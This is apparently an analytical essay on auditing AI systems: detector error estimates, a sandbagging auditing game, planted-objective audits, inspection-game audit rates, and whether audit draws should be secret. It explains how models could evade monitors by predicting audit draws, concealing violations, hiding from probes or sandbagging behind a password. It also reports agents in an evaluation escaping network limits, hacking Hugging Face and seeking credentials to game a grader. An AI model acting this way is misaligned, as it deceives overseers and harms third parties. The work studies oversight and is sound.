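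The estimate is too high if both detectors miss the same cases. Suppose there are 200 bad cases, and 100 of them are invisible to both detectors. Of the other 100, the judge catches 80 and the probe catches 50, including 40 of the judge's 80. Estimating from the overlap gives the probe a catch rate of 50% (40 of 80), but its true rate is 25% (50 of 200). A probe and a text judge should share fewer blind spots than two probes would, but that is a guess until someone measures it. The second detector also has to stay independent, which becomes harder as developers learn from its results.

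### Tests with a checkable answer

The auditor can also check the model's behaviour directly, by running code it wrote or comparing its report with the record of what it did. In the opening example, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen unflagged cases would find about 16 bad ones if the detector had got worse, but probably one or none if the model had improved. This test works very well when bad behaviour is fairly common and reviewers can recognise it. If only one unflagged case in 2,000 were bad, they would have to read about 2,000 to find one.

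Checking a model's behaviour shows what it did, but not why, or what it would do if it thought nobody was checking. A model that gets a sum wrong may be bad at arithmetic, or it may be sandbagging (hiding an ability). Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set up a game to test whether auditors could tell the difference.

A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, trained to underperform unless the input contained a secret password, and three were benign. Some models in each group had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people received the models' weights and test transcripts, along with a weaker model they knew to be benign. They didn't know the password or how the red team had made the models. They had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then 80 more in which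 they could train them.

#### How the blue team did

In the first phase, the blue team classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three benign models and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model. One of the benign models was a copy of the trusted comparison model, padded to look larger, and the blue team suspected it partly because they expected a bigger model to do better.

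The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and testing whether different prompts raised scores. The prompts often raised benign models' scores as much as sandbaggers' scores.

The blue team's deception probes did better. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Their doubts were reasonable, because the harmless habits set off false alarms that the team could see but couldn't correct for. One benign model looked deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game. Planted cases did help with Oak, the other sandbagger. When the team told Oak to underperform, its probe scores didn't rise, so they rightly disregarded that probe.

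In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for unusually large improvements. This exposed Cedar, but the final score was only two out of five. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking tasks where Oak was holding back. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points.

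Small differences in the team's estimates sometimes determined whether a classification was correct. The rules counted a benign model as correctly classified if the team gave it at most a 50% chance of sandbagging. The team gave 49% to both a benign model and Oak, a sandbagging model, so it classified the benign model correctly and Oak incorrectly.

Large improvements don't prove sandbagging, since one benign model and the trusted comparison model each gained 10 points on a task. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend, for now, that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. Developers can do this without deciding whether the model was hiding anything, but it doesn't show whether the model is aligned.

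### Changing the model's internal activity

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, an auditor can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) used such a test on a model with a planted objective. The researchers used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also exploited the other five. Because only the model's beliefs about reward models connected these behaviours, Anthropic concluded that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

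Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three worked it out, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. On the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial training data in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret.

An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt worked as well as the interpretability method. But when the researchers searched for text similar to an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate, they found only other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases, and by switching these on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. That is much stronger evidence than a high probe score,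 but it comes from an unusually convenient case. Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong.

An intervention can also create the behaviour the auditor is looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor a tool that pushed a model's activations in an "honest" direction. The models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor followed false leads. The auditor identified the real hidden behaviour in 22.3% of its attempts, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. An auditor should therefore try the same intervention on a trusted model before believing a confession.

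After their game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the sandbagging models' weights to try to disrupt the sandbagging. The models' best accuracy with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. In models that had merely been told to underperform, noise typically doubled accuracy, so an auditor who had tested the method only on those models would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

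### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia. They planted each behaviour in two ways: training on documents that described it, or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

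Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups started from the same model and had the same 14 behaviours, so the gap comes from the training methods. Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest.

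The detection rate affects how much a clean audit lowers the risk that a model is misaligned. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned and the audit never flags an aligned one. A clean result then lowers the risk to about 5% at the higher of these two detection rates, but only to 8% at the lower. Nobody knows which rate, if either, applies to misalignment that arises on its own.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural cases may be harder, because narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. The sandbagging game may overstate the difficulty of real cases in some ways and understate it in others. Its sandbaggers had learned directly when to underperform, so they never had to work it out in writing, where an auditor might have noticed. They may also have had no internal sense that they were holding back, which would leave less for a probe to find. But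 Taylor and colleagues think real sandbaggers might resist the training that so easily restored these models' performance.

### What counts as a deceptive case?

An alternative is to test detectors on real deception, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples to do it. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a case as strategic therefore requires a claim about what the model believes and wants.

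A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting more from reflex, like an opossum playing dead, than because of what the answers will make Alice believe. A detector of strategic deception that doesn't flag these answers may therefore be working correctly, but a test that labels them as deceptive will count them as misses.

Role-play causes similar confusion. In one benchmark scenario, the US president asks a Secret Service agent, played by the model, about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false reassurances but also included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When told that it was Qwen, another company's model,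 Gemini kept to this so firmly that the researchers think it may have believed it. If so, its false statements about itself were honest.

Wrong labels distort the auditor's estimate. Suppose 30 of her 100 planted lies are really role-play, and the detector correctly ignores them while catching 90% of the other 70. She will measure a true positive rate of 63% instead of 90%, and conclude that 7.3% of the model's cases are bad when the right figure is 5%.

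An auditor who looks for known falsehoods, as the probes in *Telling FIBS* did, doesn't have to judge the model's intent, but she still has to establish what the model believes. A written chain of thought can settle some cases, but if she uses only those cases, she can't tell whether her detector would catch deception that the model doesn't write down. Cases from real use are more natural but have more possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 didn't deceive strategically in ordinary use at all.

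Adversarial testing, in which a red team searches for cases that a detector misses, also has trouble with intent. If the detector is supposed to catch an agent copying a secret file, the red team can check whether the agent copied it and count the copies the detector missed. The red team has no comparable record for testing a classifier of *intentional* misalignment. It can lower the classifier's score by removing the signs of intent, but what remains may look just like an honest mistake, and reviewers can't tell whether the classifier was wrong to pass it. An auditor who needs a measured miss rate will usually have to use a detector of specific harmful actions instead, even if she wants to know whether the model meant to cause harm.

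## How often should an overseer inspect, and what do random audits deter?

Reviewing an AI agent's code or comparing its report with the record takes time, so an overseer can usually audit only part of its work. If she picks episodes at random, a model risks getting caught each time it violates a rule. Even a low audit rate can then deter violations if the consequences of getting caught are severe enough and audits usually detect violations. Evasion makes detection less likely, so she needs to audit more often to get the same deterrence.

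### The inspection game

Suppose a model can comply with a rule or violate it in each episode, and the overseer can audit the episode or leave it alone. An uncaught violation gains the model 1 and does harm that costs the overseer 20. A caught violation loses the model 9 and does no harm, so a catch is worth 20 to her. An audit costs her 1 and detects 90% of violations. With these invented numbers, the average payoffs (the model's first, then the overseer's) are:

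| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −8, −3 | +1, −20 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer never audits, the model violates, which makes auditing worthwhile. If she always audits, the model complies, and the audits are wasted. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

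Let a be the share of episodes she audits and v the share in which the model violates. A violation earns the model

−8a + 1 × (1 − a) = 1 − 9a

on average. Compliance earns 0, so the model is indifferent when a = 1/9, or 11.1%. An audit saves the overseer 17 if there is a violation and wastes 1 if there isn't, so it is worth

17v − (1 − v) = 18v − 1

which is zero when v = 1/18, or 5.6%. In general,

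a = g / [d(g + L)] and v = k / (d × r)

where g is the gain from an uncaught violation, L the loss from a caught one, d the detection rate, k the cost of an audit and r the value of a catch. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same result for audits that never miss, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which they can.

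### The paradox of penalties

The model's gains and losses don't appear in the formula for v. If the model loses 19 instead of 9 when it is caught violating, the overseer audits half as often, and the model violates exactly as often as before. This is the paradox of penalties. Ishikawa and Fontanari credit George Tsebelis with using the game to show that people often mistakenly treat the chance of getting caught as fixed, when another player chooses it.

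Evasion is worse for the overseer than a weak penalty, because the detection rate appears in the formulas for both the audit rate and the violation rate. If evasion cuts detection from 90% to 30%, audits and violations both triple.

| | Episodes audited | Episodes with a violation | Audits that catch one | Episodes with an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.0% |
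| Loss of 19 when caught | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Detection cut to 30% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 5% | 15.0% |

The share of audits that catch a violation is 5% in every row, because at that rate an audit is just worth running. An overseer who judged her audits by this share would therefore see nothing wrong once both sides had settled into the new equilibrium, even though three times as many violations were going undetected.

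To reduce violations in this game, someone has to change the overseer's incentives. If audits cost half as much, violations fall by half.

People don't follow the theory exactly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts.

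Learning can also change the result. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers rather than calculate a strategy. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, and the penalty doesn't affect the average crime rate. In a population of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour, which ends the cycle. Crime usually died out when the penalty was either very large or barely above the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

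That finding depends on nobody reinventing a behaviour that has disappeared. Reinforcement learning similarly can't reward an output that the model never produces. But a model rarely gives any behaviour a probability of exactly zero, so a violation that disappears in training might come back.

### Committing to an audit rate

The overseer does much better if she can commit to an audit rate and keep to it even after violations have stopped and every audit looks like a waste. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. At exactly 11.1%, the model is indifferent between complying and violating, but the overseer can always raise the rate slightly to make compliance strictly better (*Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014).

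| | Overseer's payoff per episode, no commitment | Overseer's payoff per episode, commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | −1.11 | −0.11 |
| Loss of 19 when caught | −1.11 | −0.06 |
| Detection cut to 30% | −3.33 | −0.33 |

Commitment also removes the paradox, since a bigger penalty lets the auditor audit half as often without causing any violations. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that raising penalties or making audits cheaper never hurts an auditor who can commit.

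In this model, people claim benefits or loans and may lie about whether they qualify. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for her. In one example, half the applicants belong to a low category and half to a high one that pays more. If she audits exactly 25% of high claims, her payoff can be as low as 0.25, but if she audits slightly more, everyone tells the truth and her payoff is almost 1.875.

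That example has no best audit rate, because any rate above 25% can be improved by lowering it slightly. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as the auditor likes. They also prove that, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments, she gains nothing by adjusting her rates after seeing how many people made each claim. If she has a fixed budget that is too small, every policy has an equilibrium in which everyone claims the highest category. In the example, that happens if she can audit no more than a quarter of all applicants.

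The AI overseer's losses also jump if her audit rate falls below 11.1%. She loses 0.12 per episode if she commits to auditing 12% of episodes, but 18.3 if she commits to 10%, because the model then always violates. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie, which isn't safe to assume about a model that may be evading a detector. If she commits to 12% because she believes an audit has a 90% chance of detecting a violation, and the chance is really 30%, she loses 19.4 per episode, far more than she would without commitment.

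Auditing just over a third of episodes costs the overseer 0.33 and deters violations at either detection rate. She should therefore base her audit rate on the lowest detection rate she finds plausible, not her best estimate. If the detection rate falls below 10%, even auditing every episode won't deter violations.

#### False alarms and displaced violations

False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize honest behavior too. In an extension of their model, Agarwal and colleagues show that deterrence depends on the gap between the true and false positive rates. Suppose audits wrongly flag 5% of honest episodes, and every flag, correct or not, carries a penalty of 10 for the AI. The required audit rate rises from 11.1% to 11.8% with 90% detection, and from 33% to 40% with 30% detection. If evasion lowered detection to 5%, no audit rate would deter misbehavior.

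Once the overseer audits enough to deter violations, further audits only add expense and false accusations. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) concludes that the best amount of auditing is the minimum that deters gaming. A company that doesn't suffer from its own false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more audits.

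Their main example is a loan applicant who can qualify honestly by earning a credential (at a cost of 0.6) or lie about assets (0.2) or income (0.3). A caught lie costs 2 more than one that succeeds. With a 5% chance of detection, lying about assets costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance of detection for both lies, earning the credential has the lowest expected cost. But if the lender checks assets at 40% and income at only 5%, the applicant will lie about income, which then costs 0.4 on average. An overseer who audits one kind of misbehaviour heavily could similarly shift an AI towards another. The example also shows that deterrence is easier when honest work is a realistic option, as Wong and colleagues found when they gave their model easier coding problems.

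#### Repeated audits

Repeated audits can find a fault that any single audit would probably miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those she checks. A particular fault has a 32% chance of discovery in one year and about 69% over three. The three-year figure assumes that misses are independent from one audit to the next, but evasion tends to make them correlated. If the same 20% of faults always escape notice, the three-year chance falls to 63%, and no number of audits would raise it above 80%.

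### Training the auditor as well

If the auditor is also a model, training can change how often it audits. Agarwal and colleagues study a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge the answers. Their basic setup has the same mixed equilibrium as the inspection game, but that equilibrium isn't stable when the models learn. They want an honest solver and almost no audits, but that state isn't an equilibrium. They therefore keep changing both models' rewards during training.

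The solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight reward tables, trained the solver and the auditor for 75 steps each, then scored the pair on new problems. The pair scored 1 for a correct, unchallenged program, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected error.

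The controller used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible score for each reward table and picks the table with the highest draw. The draws vary more for tables the controller has tried less, so it keeps experimenting. It also gave older results less weight, because the value of a reward table changes as the two models learn.

Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's outputs to 28.6%. The share ended at about 60–62% with either of two fixed reward tables, or when the solver was trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a set of less familiar problems, 57% of outputs were wrong programs, compared with 84% after training with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

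Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver produced fewer correct programs than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and by the researchers' scoring it did worse than the original model. It did decline sensibly, though. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of all problems. The researchers ran each training method only once. The solver's reward for a correct program also came from reliable tests, which an overseer wouldn't have for work that is harder to check.

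#### An auditor that stopped auditing

Partway through training with one of the fixed reward tables, the auditor was declining to challenge the solver 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little incentive to keep checking.

That explanation seems incomplete, because about 60% of the solver's outputs on new problems were still wrong programs. The reward table suggests another cause. The auditor earned 1 for a catch, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. It lost nothing by staying silent about a wrong program, so an auditor that often wrote bad tests could learn to stay silent no matter how many bugs there were.

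The same table gives the solver's rewards: 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for an uncaught error, −1 for a caught error and 0.1 for declining. On a problem the solver could solve 20% of the time, declining was better only if the auditor caught more than about a fifth of its errors. Once the auditor stopped flagging errors, guessing was always better than declining.

To guard against a silent auditor, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending every challenged answer, and a random share of the rest, to a more reliable judge. The random selection is hidden from the models. The random reviews also show how much the auditor misses, like reading a random sample of the cases a detector passed. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested the proposal.

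### When more monitoring only adds work

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign a harmful practice after a regulator detects it, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Sanctions are limited, and depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator catches it, or keeps redesigning the practice. In this model, AI monitoring can end the redesigning only if the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may give the regulator more work without reducing total harm.

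A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a practice earns a firm 1 a week until the regulator detects it, and each redesign costs 5. If detection takes ten weeks, redesigning is profitable, and the regulator makes about five detections a year. If better monitoring cuts this to six weeks, the regulator makes nearly nine a year, but the harm continues. The firm gives up only when detection takes less than five weeks. If AI tools lower the cost of a redesign to 2, the regulator has to detect the practice within two weeks, which fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the threshold rises when the firm can use AI too.

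An AI developer could fall into the same pattern by retraining a model every time auditors catch it exploiting a loophole, without closing the loophole. Each retraining might produce a new version of the exploit, and the auditors would report more and more catches.

Jin and colleagues add that false positives matter as much as detection when there are too few people to review every flag. Suppose a detector produces 500 false alarms and 20 true ones a day, and the reviewers can handle 100. They will review about 4 of the true ones. Halving the false alarms would raise that to about 7, while detecting 10% more violations would barely help.

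### What counts as a penalty for an AI system?

A developer can penalise a model by lowering its reward during training, or can retrain it, withdraw it or shut it down after a violation in deployment. Some of these responses affect the model's behaviour only if it anticipates them.

A penalty in training works even if the model doesn't anticipate audits. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model is "incentivized" towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes the behaviour more likely. If violations receive less reward than compliance on average, training should gradually make them rarer. However, this is training against a detector, so it also favours any violations that audits never catch.

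Training also learns from samples, so rare penalties give a noisy signal. At a 12% audit rate, a violation in the original example loses 0.08 on average, but 89% of violations earn the full 1. It would take roughly 6,000 violations for the average loss to become clear, compared with about 90 at a 20% audit rate. If audits instead caught 90% of violations and a caught one lost only 1, the average loss would be the same as at the 20% rate, but a handful of violations would be enough to show it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's applicants know the detection rate and the penalty, so they care only about the product of the two. For a model that learns by trial and error, frequent mild penalties should work better than rare severe ones.

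After deployment, the threat of retraining or shutdown can deter a model only if the model recognises the threat and has goals that it would frustrate. A model that breaks rules through carelessness or a habit from training meets neither condition. A scheming model might meet both, so deterrence could work best on the models that overseers fear most, but the same goals would give such a model a reason to evade audits or resist shutdown. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month also has little to lose, and if it values a violation more than the remaining month, no audit rate will deter it.

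Withdrawing a model can be useful even if it deters nothing, because it stops that model from doing further harm. If each violation has an independent 10% chance of detection, a model has an 88% chance of being caught at least once in 20 violations. The developer can then fix or withdraw every copy.

The company may respond to a penalty even if the model doesn't. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it bore the loss, and its researchers' decisions will determine any change in the next version. A regulator who penalises violations might reasonably aim to influence those decisions instead of the model's.

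### Violations that can't be undone

Deterrence depends on being able to punish the violator afterwards. If a single violation let a model copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, the developer could no longer retrain the copy or shut it down, so threatening to do so wouldn't deter the model.

The gain from such an act could also be too large for any audit rate to deter it. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the solver misbehaves even when the auditor checks everything if the gain from misbehaving is at least as large as the gap between the reward for good behaviour and the penalty. In the original example, with 90% detection and a loss of 9, auditing every episode deters a violation worth up to 81, but not one worth 1,000.

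Training also cannot teach a model to avoid the act by penalising it, because the model would first have to commit the act, perhaps many times. A developer can train on simulated versions, but then has to hope that a model that behaves well in simulation will also behave well when the opportunity is real.

Commitment also helps less here, because the violator can effectively move first. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyzes games in which an enforcer decides how to act only after seeing the offence. Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed the possibility of the violator moving first, on the grounds that nobody can credibly commit to breaking the law. But a visible, irreversible act doesn't require a credible promise, because it has already happened and the enforcer can only choose how to respond.

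For actions like these, an overseer has to check before the action takes effect and block it if necessary. She would also check every action, not a random sample. If the harm from a violation is 100,000 times the burden of a check, and a check catches 90% of violations, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 1 in 90,000. But she then relies entirely on detection. If evasion cuts the detection rate to 30%, the share of attempted violations that get through rises from 10% to 70%, and she can't compensate by checking more often.

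## Should the detector's design and the audit schedule be secret?

A random audit deters violations only if the model can't tell beforehand which episodes the overseer will check. If it can tell, it can comply in those episodes and break the rules in the rest. This is a strong reason to hide the random draw that decides whether the overseer audits a given episode. The case for hiding the detector's design is weaker.

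An overseer could keep the detector's design secret, meaning the type of tool, its inputs and its training examples. She could instead publish the design but hide the parameters, which for a probe are its learned weights and threshold. Or she could publish both and hide only the draw.

### Public methods and secret keys

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret, has to stay hidden, because a random key is impossible to deduce and quick to replace if it leaks. Many people know a cipher's design, and replacing it takes years. Modern cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and publish their algorithms, which lets outsiders find flaws before an enemy does.

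The overseer can announce that she audits 12% of episodes and how she chooses them, as long as she keeps the random numbers used in the draw secret, like a cryptographic key. Announcing the rate may even help, since audits can't deter a model that doesn't expect them.

A probe's parameters are less like a key, because they aren't random. They depend on the inspected model and the training examples, so anyone with the model and similar examples could probably find a similar direction in its activations. If the parameters leak, refitting the probe on the same data will produce nearly the same probe.

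Secrecy also does little to stop training from selecting for activations that evade a probe. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model received rewards and penalties but no description of the probe, and training still shifted its activations in ways that lowered the probe's score.

A secret design might help more against a model that evades deliberately. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can pass for a different one by matching it only on the distinctions the evaluator draws. The proof concerns evaluators that judge behaviour, but similar reasoning applies to probes. A model that knew which layer a probe read would have to disguise only what the probe could detect there. It would have to disguise much more if it didn't know the layer.

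### What happens when the draw leaks?

Overseers can use random audits to estimate how often an agent breaks the rules. If an overseer audits 20% of 1,000 episodes and finds 20 violations, she divides by 0.2 and estimates 100 violations in total. This works whatever the agent's motives are, provided its behaviour doesn't depend on which episodes are chosen for audit.

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, calculate how wrong the estimate can be if the agent gets some clue about the draw before it acts. Let a be the audit rate, v₁ the violation rate in audited episodes and v₀ the rate in unaudited ones. The true rate is

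a × v₁ + (1 − a) × v₀

but the overseer sees only audited episodes, so her estimate averages v₁. It is therefore too low by

(1 − a) × (v₀ − v₁)

The difference v₀ − v₁ can't be larger than D, which measures how well the agent can distinguish the two kinds of episode. D is 0 if the agent can only guess and 1 if it can always tell them apart.

Suppose the agent can tell whether an episode is audited with at best 70% accuracy, in both audited and unaudited episodes. D is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the agent breaks the rules whenever it thinks an episode is unaudited, it does so in 70% of unaudited episodes and 30% of audited ones. With a 20% audit rate, the true violation rate is 62%, but the estimate from audited episodes is 30%. The error of 32 points equals (1 − 0.2) × 0.4.

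If the agent can always tell whether an episode will be audited, the error can reach about 80 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues simulated this worst case by telling a scripted agent which episodes had been drawn for audit. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of 500 episodes, while the estimated rate was 0.0%. The upper limit that the overseer would have reported, which includes a margin for chance, was only 6.1%.

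The effect was much smaller in a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Even with the audit draw fully visible, its violation rate fell only from 22.1% in unaudited episodes to 14.6% in audited ones. At a 20% audit rate, that 7.5-point gap makes the estimated violation rate 6 points too low. In a separate live run of 4,000 episodes, the gap was 4.8 points.

The model was also following instructions that Zhu and colleagues had planted in its input. They found no statistically reliable evidence that it would exploit the draw unprompted. A more capable model might exploit a leak more fully, but their experiments don't show whether it would.

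#### Why more auditing doesn't fix the estimate

Auditing more episodes brings the overseer's estimate closer to the truth, but it also shrinks the margin she allows for chance, so the limit she reports can fall below the true rate sooner. Zhu and colleagues calculated this from their recorded data, with the audit draw fully visible.

| Audit rate | Average error | Margin for chance after 4,000 episodes | Episodes until the reported limit typically fails |
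|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 points | 8.0 points | about 4,900 |
| 20% | 6.0 points | 3.6 points | about 1,600 |
| 50% | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | about 1,500 |

After 4,000 episodes, the margin is still wide enough to cover the error at a 5% audit rate but not at 20%, so an overseer who audits more would report a limit that is too low. Collecting more episodes makes this worse, because the margin keeps shrinking while the error stays the same. If the agent can always tell which episodes are audited and fully exploits this, she would have to audit 95% of them to guarantee an error of no more than 5 points.

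If she knows an upper bound on D, she can add (1 − a) times that bound to her limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only the audited results can do better. But the bound has to come from how the system is built. Trying to tell audited and unaudited episodes apart can reveal a leak, but failing to do so doesn't rule one out.

#### Drawing after the action is final

The overseer avoids the problem if she waits until an action is final before deciding at random whether to audit it. The agent can't then change the action in response to the draw. If she makes each draw independently, past draws don't help the agent predict future ones either.

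Some audit draws have to happen before the agent acts, such as when the overseer can't store the evidence, or when the agent asks a human for permission and she has to decide beforehand whether to audit that request. Audited and unaudited episodes then have to look the same to the agent until it has acted. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the reported limit was high enough in 99.3% of trials when the audits revealed nothing to the agent, compared with 0.7% when the draw was visible.

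Random audits are better than a fixed schedule, such as checking every tenth episode, or a fixed rule, such as checking every large payment, because the agent can work out either one. The overseer can still audit large payments more often than small ones, as long as each draw is random and she accounts for each group's audit rate when she calculates her estimate.

Auditing afterwards can't block a violation, so it doesn't help with irreversible acts. It also underestimates the violation rate when auditors miss violations. If they detect only 30% of the violations they examine, the estimate will be 70% too low, even if nobody can predict which cases they will audit.

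### When rare audits deter every agent

A leaked draw weakens deterrence as well as estimation. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how hard to try to hide it. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

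The last condition is easier to meet with AI than with people, because a developer writes the training objective and can set a penalty far larger than any fine an employee could pay. In the inspection game, an overseer who can commit to an audit rate can audit less often if the penalty is larger. Gans and Holden show that this stops working if the agent can spend resources to learn whether it will be audited.

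In the earlier example, an undetected violation is worth 1 to the agent and an audit detects 90% of violations. Suppose the agent can learn the draw at a cost of c. It then breaks the rule only when it won't be audited, which gives it an average payoff of

(1 − a) − c

To deter this, the overseer must audit at a rate of at least 1 − c. The penalty doesn't affect this minimum because an agent that knows the audit draw in advance never gets caught.

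| Loss when caught | Audit rate needed, secret draw | Draw can be learned at a cost of 0.9 | Draw can be learned at a cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 80% |
| 99 | 1.1% | 10% | 80% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10% | 80% |

With a loss of 9, an agent that must give up 0.9 to learn the draw gains nothing from learning it. If the loss is 99, the overseer would like to audit only 1.1% of episodes, but at that rate the agent benefits from learning the draw. Keeping the draw secret therefore matters most for rare, severe audits, which look the most efficient.

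Large penalties also fail if the agent would lose less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation. In that case, no penalty or audit rate deters every type of agent. The developer has to keep better evidence, make violations less rewarding or make them harder to hide. An AI agent may use the developer's computing resources to hide a violation, in which case it may lose nothing by hiding it.

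More auditing can even reduce the share of violations that the overseer catches. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 10 if she catches it. Concealing the violation reduces the agent's gain by 2 but cuts the chance that an audit exposes it from 90% to 10%. At a 20% audit rate, the agent does better without concealment, and she catches 18% of violations. At a 40% rate, it does better by concealing, and she catches only 4%. If she looked only at the number of violations caught, she might think that the agent's behavior had improved.

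Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the odds. As the last section explained, a severe penalty may have little effect on a model that learns by trial and error if the penalty is rare enough. A loss of 999 would therefore be less useful in training than it appears in the table, even if the draw is secret.

#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answers they found. Gans and Holden report that many agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but kept attacking to find ways to defeat a check on how they had obtained them. A published description of the benchmark had led the agents to expect this check,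 but OpenAI's grader didn't run one.

Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had searched for exposed credentials largely to learn how the grader worked. This weakens the case for protecting a detector by hiding its design, because uncertainty about the grader was one of the reasons the agents attacked. If a grader's rules are fixed in advance, agents can look for them. If OpenAI had announced that it would choose the checks at random after the agents finished, there would have been no selection for them to find while they worked.

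Gans and Holden conclude that the penalty was too small and that OpenAI had fixed the grader too early. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stopping earned nothing, and a disqualified agent could lose only credit that it was unlikely to earn honestly. If an unauthorised attempt has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 and no other downside, it is worth 0.1, which is more than an agent gets for stopping. A credit of 0.2 for stopping would make stopping the better choice.

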